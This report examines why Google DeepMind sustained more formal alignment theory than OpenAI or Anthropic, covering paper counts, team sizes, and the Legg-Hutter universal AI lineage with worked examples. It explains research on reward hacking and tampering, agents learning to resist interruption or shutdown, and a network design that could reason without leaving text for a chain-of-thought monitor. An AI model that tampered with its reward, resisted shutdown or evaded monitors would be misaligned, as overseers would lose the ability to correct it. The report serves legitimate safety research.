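# Why DeepMind sustained more alignment theory than OpenAI or Anthropic

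## The three laboratories and what counts as alignment theory

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are three of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All three employ people to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Most of this research is experimental, which means that researchers train a model, probe it and report how it behaved. A smaller part is mathematical. In the usual account, DeepMind has kept researchers on the mathematical part for about a decade, much of the comparable work at OpenAI ended when the people doing it left, and Anthropic has mostly chosen experiments. This account may depend partly on what one counts as alignment theory, so this report defines its terms before offering explanations.

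### What alignment is about

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, rather than writing out their behaviour by hand, and they get whatever system scores well. Suppose a company trains an agent to handle customer complaints and rewards it for every complaint it closes. The company meant the reward to measure customer satisfaction, but the agent can score well by closing complaints without reading them.

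Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at DeepMind and later led it at OpenAI, described the problem on his website in a few questions, which Business Insider quoted when DeepMind hired him. He asked how to design or learn a good objective, how to give an agent an incentive to act in people's interests, and how to keep it from degenerate solutions, such as the unread complaints.

Supervision also matters, because people cannot reliably reward the right behaviour if they cannot follow what a system is doing. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe the ideal as supervision close to that of a human who fully understood the system's reasons for its output. They doubt that even this would be enough, because a system can meet situations unlike its training and act in ways its overseers would have rejected. Alignment therefore covers both what a system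 aims at and whether people can detect and correct a wrong aim.

### Four kinds of alignment theory

Alignment theory means work whose main result is a definition, theorem, proof or formal model about whether AI systems pursue intended goals or can be overseen. A paper on alignment whose main result is experimental does not count.

Two papers from DeepMind show the difference. Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. DeepMind's safety team argued that on hard tasks a model needs the chain of thought to reach the answer at all, so a monitor that reads it should find something informative. Shah and Farquhar (2026) recount in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team then tested the argument on language models in one paper and defined a measure of how far it applies to a given network design in another. Both papers serve the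 same argument, but only the one that defines the measure is alignment theory.

The most abstract work of this sort consists of theorems about idealised agents. These are mathematical decision-makers, usually ones that choose optimally, that researchers study in place of trained systems. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's incomputable ideal agent, is the extreme case. Shah and Farquhar report a recent example by their colleagues. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent competent at a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour.

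A toy case shows how the recovery works. Suppose a lever opens a door with probability $p$, which the agent knows and the observer does not. The observer announces $n$ pulls and lets the agent choose between two goals, "the door opens at most $k$ times" and "the door opens more than $k$ times". An agent that wants to succeed picks the likelier one. As the observer raises $k$ from zero, the choice flips once, at the median number of openings, which always lies within one of $np$. The flip point divided by $n$ is therefore within $1/n$ of $p$. If the agent switches at $k = 30$ out of 100 pulls, $p$ is between 0.29 and 0.31, and the observer has learned the agent's belief without looking inside it. The toy case assumes that the agent chooses perfectly. The theorem is more useful because, as Shah and Farquhar note, it does not need strong assumptions about rationality.

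Proofs about oversight methods establish the conditions under which a procedure for supervising AI systems gives right answers. The main example is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. Shah and colleagues summarise the original result as a guarantee for optimal debaters and stress that real systems are not optimal. Much of the later theory is meant to close the gap between optimal debaters and real systems.

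Mathematical accounts of trained networks start from the network designs that companies actually use. Opaque Serial Depth, the measure in the chain-of-thought example, belongs to this category. A standard language model passes each piece of text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row before it has to write something down. Suppose a task needs 1,000 consecutive steps and the network can manage 100 at a stretch. It must then write at least nine times along the way, and a monitor can read what it wrote. A new design with a limit of 1,000 could finish the task without writing anything for the monitor to read. Shah and Farquhar note that the argument establishes that the relevant information has to pass through the written text, but not that a person could understand it.

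Not all mathematical work on networks counts as alignment theory. The same team studied grokking, in which a network's performance on unseen examples jumps long after it has mastered its training examples. They produced an explanation and used it to predict several new phenomena correctly. This is good theory, but it concerns how networks learn, so it counts as alignment theory only under a generous definition. Shah and colleagues had hoped it would help with safety, but they concede that it mostly hasn't, and they decided to invest no more in that area.

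The last kind of alignment theory is conceptual analysis without proofs, which produces a set of distinctions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorted the accidents that machine learning systems might cause into five research problems by where each originates. Two of the five come from giving a system the wrong objective, which can lead it to cause side effects that the objective ignores or to collect reward without doing the task. The paper proves nothing about these problems, but it counts as alignment theory because it defines them well enough for other people to work on them.

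Conceptual analysis is also the easiest category to stretch. Almost any thoughtful essay on AI risk draws distinctions, so a laboratory could look theoretical just because its staff blog a lot. A difference between laboratories that appears only in conceptual analysis therefore deserves less weight than one that appears in theorems.

### What "sustained" means

Three measures distinguish a sustained effort in alignment theory from a good theorem that a laboratory never follows up: the laboratory's output over time, the research posts its staff hold in the field, and whether the work continues when individuals leave.

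Output over time measures whether work keeps appearing without long gaps. DeepMind's research on agents' incentives plausibly meets this standard. Shah and colleagues called it "long-running" in 2024, and the world-models proof is among the results that Shah and Farquhar report two years later. Raw paper counts can mislead, though, because teams change size. Shah and colleagues say that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to the time they wrote, which together make it 1.9 times as large. If a team grew that much and kept publishing the same number of theory papers, its theory output per person would fall by almost half.

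"Posts held" measures whether a laboratory pays people to do theory as their job. This is hard to observe because teams merge and change names. The hiring notice *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* traces the present team to two earlier ones, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. A team's size doesn't show how many of its members prove theorems, and even the size can be uncertain. When a reader of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* asked on the Alignment Forum how large the team was, the reply was that anything between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries.

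Papers also don't reliably show who works at a lab. According to Shah and colleagues, much of DeepMind's work on causal incentives involves outside members of a working group on the subject, so a paper with a DeepMind name on it may include work that DeepMind did not fund.

Survival when individuals leave is the most demanding of the three, since it separates an institution's commitment from a person's. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). After he announced his departure, a commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research the company had left. Another replied that Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. The leadership post survived, but that doesn't show that the same kind of research did, because a new leader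 can keep every position on the team and change what everyone works on.

### Dates and safety teams

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2010 with Shane Legg and others. Google bought it in 2014 (Semafor, *Google DeepMind boss steps down*, 2026). On 20 April 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) announced the merger that created it, between DeepMind and Google Brain, a research group started within Google in 2011.

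OpenAI introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015). Anthropic came out of OpenAI. Its president, Daniela Amodei, says in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* that a team of seven moved over together at the beginning of 2021.

The safety teams are harder to date. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Leike, Victoria Krakovna and Pedro Ortega into an AI safety group, but could not establish when the group began. The hires had arrived by mid-2017 at the latest. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017), a July interview, lists a paper on learning from human preferences that Leike, Legg and other researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI wrote together.

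OpenAI's team is about the same age. Dario Amodei joined from Google Brain in 2016, and TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) introduced him as team lead for safety research. Anthropic's team needs no separate date, since the company called itself "an AI safety and research company" in its first funding announcement (Anthropic, 2021). With Amodei as chief executive, it said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research".

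DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams at roughly the same time, so a head start of many years cannot explain the difference between them. Anthropic has existed for less than six years, too short a time to have sustained anything for a decade, so it is fairer to compare its record with what the others did from 2021 onwards.

Researchers' moves between laboratories also make it harder to assign credit. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists three authors at Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in April 2023, and one each at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI correctly presents the paper as partly its own work, and Anthropic's 2021 announcement lists it among its team's earlier research. All three laboratories could therefore claim the paper, although none of its authors worked at DeepMind when it appeared. The sensible rule is to credit a work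 to whoever employed its authors when they wrote it, which excludes Google Brain's papers from before the merger from DeepMind's record.

### Four tests for an explanation

It is easy to think of reasons why DeepMind might have done more theory, and most of them sound right on first hearing. An explanation has to do better than that:

1. The supposed cause came before the work.
2. It differed between the laboratories.
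3. There is a traceable mechanism: a hire, a supervisor, a budget, a rule for promotion, something that leads from the cause to the papers.
4. When the cause weakened, the work weakened too.

The order of events is the easiest thing to check, and checking it helps avoid mistaking an effect for a cause. For example, a laboratory that already employs theorists will tend to write job descriptions that suit theorists, and someone who later reads those descriptions might think they are why the theorists came.

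Public concern about dangerous AI cannot explain why DeepMind sustained more alignment theory, because all three companies expressed it. OpenAI's founding announcement warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage if people built or used it incorrectly. Anthropic included safety in its description of itself, and Google DeepMind states that it works to build AI "safely and responsibly". Concern may well be necessary, since a company indifferent to the risks would be unlikely to pay for this research. DeepMind's leaders could have been more worried than the others, or worried in a different way, but that claim would need its own evidence.

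The mechanisms are thinly documented. Shah and colleagues name Legg, a DeepMind founder, as the "executive sponsor" of its safety team, and Google DeepMind (2025) adds that he leads the company's AGI Safety Council. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) These sources link a founder to the team, but neither describes him protecting theorists from a cut or a reassignment. The claim that he did is an inference from his position, perhaps a good one, and should be presented as an inference.

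When a possible cause of sustained theory work weakens, because researchers resign, leaders change jobs or companies reorganise, one can look at what happened to the theory afterwards. This is the closest thing to an experiment that the history offers, but it is messy because several possible causes tend to change together, and with only three laboratories there are few other cases to check against. Papers also lag behind the decisions that lead to them. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), and a change that recent can hardly show yet in what the theorists publish.

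## Whether DeepMind really did more theory

### What the paper counts show

The obvious way to check the usual account is to count papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), researchers at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), did this for all three companies in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They included a paper if one of the companies published it on its website or employed its first author. They found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fitted it best.

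| Category | Papers | Theory that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Oversight methods such as debate |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Mathematics of trained networks |
| Robustness | 10 | |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Some results on idealised agents |
| Honest AI | 3 | |
| Safety by design | 2 | Most results on idealised agents |
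| Unlearning | 2 | |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | |

No category in the mapping that Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) posted to the forum LessWrong corresponds to alignment theory. The closest is "safety by design", which includes attempts to define agency and optimisation rigorously but has only two papers. Delaney said in the comments that one of them was *Discovering Agents*, a DeepMind paper. Two papers are too few to rank three companies, and the category leaves out any proofs about debate.

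The method also undercounted DeepMind. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher there, commented that the data missed about half of DeepMind's work in his field. Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had none of the search keywords in their titles and weren't linked on DeepMind's website. Anthropic's informal "Circuits Updates" were included because Anthropic's website listed them as papers.

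Anthropic still leads in interpretability when the omitted papers are counted. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17 papers, although their heading gives the total as 19. Even if DeepMind wrote the other seven of those 19, adding the three formal papers that Conmy listed as clear omissions would bring DeepMind to only 10. The total paper count does depend on the method. IAPS's web summary, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, gives 61 papers, apparently from a first version in which a coding error had excluded some.

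*How much of ML research is about AI safety* is a newer count that covers every paper accepted at three large machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, except for one 2026 conference that had not yet taken place. It used a language model to sort 55,794 papers by title and abstract, which labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of these, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Only 27 of the 2,328 fall under agent foundations, the nearest category to work on idealised agents, and the published totals do not divide those 27 by company. The count also leaves out preprints and blog posts, where much alignment theory appears.

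*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger set of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. But its OpenAI and Anthropic website papers come from the IAPS mapping, so its data are not an independent check on that mapping.

These counts show that DeepMind publishes more safety research in total, but finding out whether it publishes more theory requires looking at the work itself.

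### OpenAI

OpenAI's early theory was about oversight. Its researchers proposed debate in 2018, and that year Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, which described iterated amplification. In this method, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of an AI model. The developer trains a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, then repeats the process with the new model.

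If every question splits into two, then after ten rounds a single answer from the model replaces 1,024 small ones. But errors accumulate. A model that gets each small question right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, gets all 1,024 right only 36% of the time. The 2018 paper tried the method on simple algorithmic problems and did not prove that it would stay reliable, so it counts as conceptual analysis rather than a proof about oversight.

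Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, worked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024 on the theoretical foundations of AI safety. His best-known result from that period is a way to watermark a language model's text. For each candidate word $i$, to which the model gives probability $p_i$, a secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking number $r_i$ between 0 and 1. The system picks the word with the largest $r_i^{1/p_i}$.

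This is the same as picking the smallest value of $-\ln(r_i)/p_i$. Each value follows an exponential distribution with rate $p_i$, so candidate $i$ has the smallest value with probability exactly $p_i$. The watermark therefore leaves the probability of each word unchanged. Someone with the key can recompute the $r_i$ and see that the chosen words have higher values than chance would give.

The result is elegant, but it counts as alignment theory only under a broad definition, because it helps people tell whether a machine wrote something rather than whether the machine was pursuing the right goal.

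OpenAI's work on prover-verifier games, from July 2024, doesn't count as theory either, despite its mathematical name. The researchers trained a strong model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a weaker model could check, and found that the solutions also became easier for people to check. The game has a formal theory behind it, but the paper's main result is experimental.

The strongest evidence that theory continued at OpenAI comes from Adam Kalai, a computer scientist there. In September 2025 he and three co-authors published *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They proved a lower bound on how often a model that fits its training data well will state falsehoods, and analysed how tests encourage models to guess.

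Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of its answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so it should always guess. Now let a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. Guessing pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

where $p$ is the model's confidence, and this simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.75$ a wrong answer costs three points, and the unsure model does better to admit ignorance. This is a formal account of a score that rewards something other than what developers want, so it is alignment theory, though it concerns a narrower problem than most of DeepMind's work does.

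In November 2025 Kalai and two academic co-authors, Yael Kalai and Or Zamir, followed it with *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. Their algorithm combines several models and declines to answer when they agree too little. They proved a bound on its risk that depends on the safest models in the group. OpenAI was therefore still proving safety theorems well after the departures that are said to have ended its theory work.

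### Anthropic

Anthropic's mathematics mostly concerns trained networks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, from December 2021, studied small versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. It removed some components and rewrote the rest as a sum of separate paths from input to output, so a researcher can work out separately what each path contributes to the prediction.

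*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) examined how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, for example, the network can arrange the features as arrows pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When one feature is active, it produces a false signal of $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ along each of its two neighbours and a negative signal along the other two. The network can set the negative signals to zero and remove the remaining false signals with a small negative bias. The arrangement works well only if features are rarely active together.

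This helps explain why individual neurons are hard to interpret, since one neuron may help represent several unrelated features. It doesn't by itself establish anything about a system's goals or whether people can oversee it. Whether it counts as alignment theory depends on how much weight one gives to the problem the researchers hoped to solve.

More recent papers from Anthropic's researchers and fellows include formal results alongside experiments. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), researchers gave a language model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, picked up the preference. The paper also includes a theorem about why this can happen.

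The argument is short. Let $\Delta$ be the small change that turned the original model into the teacher, and let $J$ describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its parameters. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the original's by about $J\Delta$. A student that starts from the original and takes one small training step to close this gap moves in the direction $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

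$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The student can't move away from the teacher on that step, whatever the training data are about. This theorem matters for oversight because filtering the data for suspicious content would not remove the effect. The paper's main result is still the experiment, so the paper does not count as theory under this report's definition.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) is similar. It splits a model's errors into a consistent part and a part that varies between attempts, and defines incoherence as the share that varies. The definition matters for alignment because a system that reliably pursues a wrong goal needs different safeguards from one that behaves erratically. But most of the paper measures how incoherence changes across models and tasks.

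### DeepMind

DeepMind's record starts in 2016 with *Safely Interruptible Agents*, in which Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford analysed when a learning agent will not learn to resist interruption. The run of formal papers from 2022 onwards makes the comparison with the other two laboratories clearest:

- **2022:** Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt showed how to give an agent an objective that removes its reason to influence certain parts of the world.
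- **2022:** *Discovering Agents* defined an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently, and gave algorithms for finding such systems.
- **2023:** Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave conditions under which training leaves an agent with a tendency to avoid shutdown.
- **2023:** DeepMind researchers proved a new guarantee for debate in which an honest debater needs only limited computation.
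- **2024:** Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to many changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it.
- **2025:** *General agents contain world models* extended this line of argument to agents that pursue many different goals.
- **2026:** The safety team defined Opaque Serial Depth, the measure behind its argument about chain-of-thought monitoring.

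All but the last of these concern idealised agents or oversight methods. Several use causal influence diagrams, which map what an agent knows, controls and wants. DeepMind produced at least one formal result every year from 2022 to 2026, whereas the OpenAI work described above has a gap of several years between the 2018 debate paper and Kalai's 2025 papers.

The companies differ much less in conceptual analysis. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, for example, argued that standard training methods could produce systems that seek power. Richard Ngo was at OpenAI when he and two academics first published it in 2022.

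### Adjusting for size

A fair comparison has to account for team size. If DeepMind's safety team had 30 to 50 people in August 2024, its reported growth implies it had 16 to 26 at the start of 2023.

Suppose the team was about that size throughout 2022 and grew steadily afterwards. Over the 31 months that the IAPS mapping covers, its members would then have worked 50 person-years if the team had 30 people in August 2024, or 83 if it had 50. Five of the formal papers listed above appeared in that period, which is one per 10 person-years for the smaller team and one per 17 for the larger. The choice of whom to count as a team member therefore changes the person-years per paper by about two-thirds. Both figures also treat everyone on the team as a potential theorist, though not everyone was.

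The best public figure for OpenAI is an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had worked on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. Thirty people working throughout the same 31 months would have contributed 78 person-years. At the slower of DeepMind's two rates, that would be enough time for about five formal papers, and half that time would be enough for two. None of the OpenAI papers described above from those months clearly meets the definition of alignment theory.

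This comparison is rough, because Kokotajlo may have drawn the boundary differently from DeepMind's team. But it suggests that a shortage of safety researchers alone doesn't explain OpenAI's lack of theory. Their choice of what to work on seems to matter more.

No comparable figure exists for Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies roughly how many technical staff worked in each safety team. Anthropic named several teams, including alignment science and interpretability, and OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, but neither gave staff numbers. None of the names refers to theory, though this is weak evidence, since Kalai's papers show that theorems can come from a company that doesn't advertise a theory team.

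Even where headcounts exist, they may be the wrong measure. Total laboratory size could also matter, because a large organisation can more easily employ a few people on an unfashionable topic. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman advises giving a smaller laboratory more credit for the same output, but admits that size is "too hard to measure".

The conference count can serve as a substitute because it measures how much safety research each company produces overall. DeepMind's 107 papers are about 1.4 times OpenAI's 74 and 2.1 times Anthropic's 51. If all three devoted the same share of their safety research to theory, we would expect three or four theory papers at OpenAI and two or three at Anthropic for every five at DeepMind.

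The list above has five DeepMind papers on idealised agents from 2022 to 2025, and the records for OpenAI and Anthropic have none. DeepMind accounts for 46% of the three companies' combined appearances on safety papers. If each paper on idealised agents had a 46% chance of coming from DeepMind, the chance that all five did would be $0.46^5$, or about 2%. On this calculation, DeepMind's greater output explains some of its lead but probably not all of it.

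The calculation treats the five papers as independent, but Everitt is an author of four of them. If there were only two independent choices, one to support his line of work and one to support Krakovna and Kramár's, the chance would be $0.46^2$, or 21%. The apparent difference between institutions could partly reflect where one productive researcher happened to work.

Total staff numbers could explain more. If DeepMind employed four times as many people as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and papers on idealised agents came in proportion to staff, all five papers would come from DeepMind about a third of the time. Size would then be enough to explain the absence of this work elsewhere, but not why OpenAI's safety team, apparently about as large as DeepMind's, produced so little formal work in the same period.

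Outside co-authors also complicate the size comparison, because *How much of ML research is about AI safety* identifies DeepMind as the leading organisation on only 42 of its 107 papers.

### Counting the mathematics of trained networks

The ranking depends most on whether the mathematics of trained networks counts as alignment theory. If it doesn't, DeepMind comes first and Anthropic has almost nothing. If it does, Anthropic gains *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and *Toy Models of Superposition*, both part of a research programme it has pursued since its first year. DeepMind gains its work on grokking, so it probably still has more formal papers, but it would then be wrong to say that Anthropic neglected theory.

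Counting all interpretability research as theory would go too far. Much of it tries to explain how networks work, but most of the papers report what researchers found inside particular models, and including them would remove the distinction between theory and experiment that the comparison is meant to test. With them included, Anthropic's 12 papers in the IAPS mapping would make it roughly DeepMind's equal, and either could rank higher.

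The choice of dates also affects the comparison. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* appeared in December 2021, just before the period that Delaney and colleagues studied. That period also leaves out OpenAI's 2018 work and Kalai's two papers from 2025.

### Work the companies did not publish

These comparisons rely on public work, and companies have reasons to keep research private. Delaney and colleagues note that publication can help competitors, or help attackers get around a safeguard. Sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. A record based on papers can therefore miss theory such as Aaronson's watermark, which he first described publicly in a talk.

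Unpublished work could create a false gap only if OpenAI and Anthropic left a larger share of their theory unpublished than DeepMind did. That could happen if DeepMind encouraged its theorists to publish and the others did not. But a theorem about idealised agents gives a competitor little it could use in a product, so secrecy should affect this work less than research on topics such as blocking attacks. Delaney and colleagues also expect safety by design to bring companies little commercial benefit or publicity, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have had little reason to do much of it in private. Unpublished work could change the size of DeepMind's lead, but there is no evidence that it would reverse it.

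### What remains of the premise

In its narrowest form, the premise is that DeepMind published formal work on idealised agents every year from 2022 to 2025, along with at least one new proof about debate, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable public series on idealised agents. This is compatible with Kalai's theoretical papers at OpenAI and Anthropic's mathematical work on transformers. But the claim rests on a few papers, most with Everitt as an author, so the explanation may have as much to do with why a few people stayed at DeepMind as with the company's view of theory.

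## The universal AI lineage of Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter

A few theorists might have settled at DeepMind partly because a theorist helped found it. Shane Legg did his doctorate with Marcus Hutter at IDSIA, an AI research institute in Switzerland. The two developed universal AI, a programme that defines intelligence as performance across all computable environments. People who had worked with Hutter then helped write some of DeepMind's first safety papers. According to the lineage argument, DeepMind did alignment theory because of this shared training. Whether that is right depends partly on whether the mathematics of universal AI leads to questions about safety.

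### A score for any agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make it exact, they let an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how well things are going. Almost any task fits this description, from guessing coin tosses to playing chess. An agent's score is

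$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action after any history. The environment $\mu$ belongs to $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

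Take just two environments, a simple one with $K = 3$ and a more complex one with $K = 5$. Their weights are $1/8$ and $1/32$. A specialist earns 0.1 in the simple environment and 1.0 in the complex one, while a generalist earns 0.6 and 0.4:

$$\Upsilon(\text{specialist}) = \frac{0.1}{8} + \frac{1.0}{32} \approx 0.044, \qquad \Upsilon(\text{generalist}) = \frac{0.6}{8} + \frac{0.4}{32} \approx 0.088.$$

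The specialist has the higher unweighted average, but the generalist scores twice as high because it does better in the environments that are weighted most heavily. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that remembers which actions earned rewards.

They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. Another, technical worry is that program length depends on the programming language. A language that swapped the two lengths in the example would put the specialist ahead, by 0.128 to 0.069. Changing the language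 can alter $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, but even ten bits change a weight by a factor of about a thousand.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The measure $\Upsilon$ grew out of Hutter's work on AIXI, an agent he introduced in 2000. No agent can score higher on $\Upsilon$ than AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as one it might be in and gives each a starting probability based on $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over all possible futures.

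Nobody can run AIXI. It relies on the complexity of each environment, which is the length of the shortest program that describes it. Finding that program requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever produce an answer. Even if all the complexities were known, planning would take far too much computation. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible responses at each step, there are $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, possible sequences of just 20 steps.

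AIXI is also optimal only on average across environments, weighted by its starting probabilities (its prior), which doesn't guarantee success in any particular one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result that with a badly chosen prior, AIXI may never act optimally, even after unlimited experience. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) compare the theory to thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. They concede that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

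### Why this formalism leads to safety questions

In this framework, the reward is a signal from the environment, and the formula doesn't include what the designers meant by it. An environment where the agent can access its own reward sensor is a computable environment like any other. If honest work there earns 0.7 and rewiring the sensor earns 0.95, an agent scores higher by rewiring the sensor. This is reward tampering, an agent's interference with the process that produces or reports its reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau wrote about delusion and survival in intelligent agents in 2011, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) still cites them for the argument that a capable reward maximiser would seize its reward channel.

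Shutdown raises a similar problem. An agent that expects positive rewards has a reason to stay on if it would collect none after being switched off. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) models death as a permanent move to a state with zero reward, and examines agents whose rewards are all negative, for which death is the best available outcome. A seemingly harmless change, such as subtracting 1 from every reward on a scale from 0 to 1, could therefore make an agent seek shutdown instead of avoiding it.

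These arguments identify a problem for ideal agents. DeepMind's researchers then asked which learning methods have it and what could be done about it.

### Safely Interruptible Agents

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. The designers want it to carry boxes, but it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and takes it inside. If an interrupted trip earns nothing and each trip counts as one job, going outside earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so the interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors.

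The proposed solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its environment. During an interruption, the agent follows a different rule, such as "stop moving". An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up choosing as well as an optimal agent that expects no further interruptions.

Two standard learning methods differ on this test. Both Q-learning and Sarsa keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step they move the estimate towards a target:

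$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, which during an interruption is the one the operator forced on it. The interruption therefore lowers Sarsa's estimate but does not change Q-learning's target.

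A small example shows the consequence. An agent in room 1 can stay there for 0.9 per step, or use room 2 as well and earn 1 per step. In room 2, however, an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. Let $\gamma = 0.5$. Without interruptions, using room 2 is worth $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$, and staying put is worth 1.8. If the operator intervenes at least half the time, using room 2 is worth at most

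$$1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{0.5^2}{1 - 0.5} = 1.75.$$

Sarsa learns to stay in room 1, where nobody can interrupt it, while Q-learning still values room 2 at 2 and keeps using it. A small change fixes Sarsa. During an interruption, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version passes the test.

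The proofs only hold if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, so the operator cannot interrupt it with certainty from the start. For example, the operator can interrupt it with probability $1 - 1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a situation, which reaches 99% on the 10,000th visit.

The last part of the paper is about universal AI. Because AIXI may stop exploring too soon, Orseau and Armstrong use a different ideal agent, which Tor Lattimore and Hutter had designed to explore at random from time to time. They prove that a modified version of this agent is safely interruptible in every deterministic computable environment, in a weaker sense that averages over time. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist shutdown.

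The theorem is limited. It assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward, and the agent it describes doesn't prepare for interruptions, even ones it could predict. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether the result extends to policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly instead of deriving it from estimates like $Q$. This matters because companies now mostly use policy search when they apply reinforcement learning to language models.

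### When the reward signal is wrong

A year later, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that the agent observes its true reward. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, a corruption function turns the true reward of each state into the reward the agent observes. They judge an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start.

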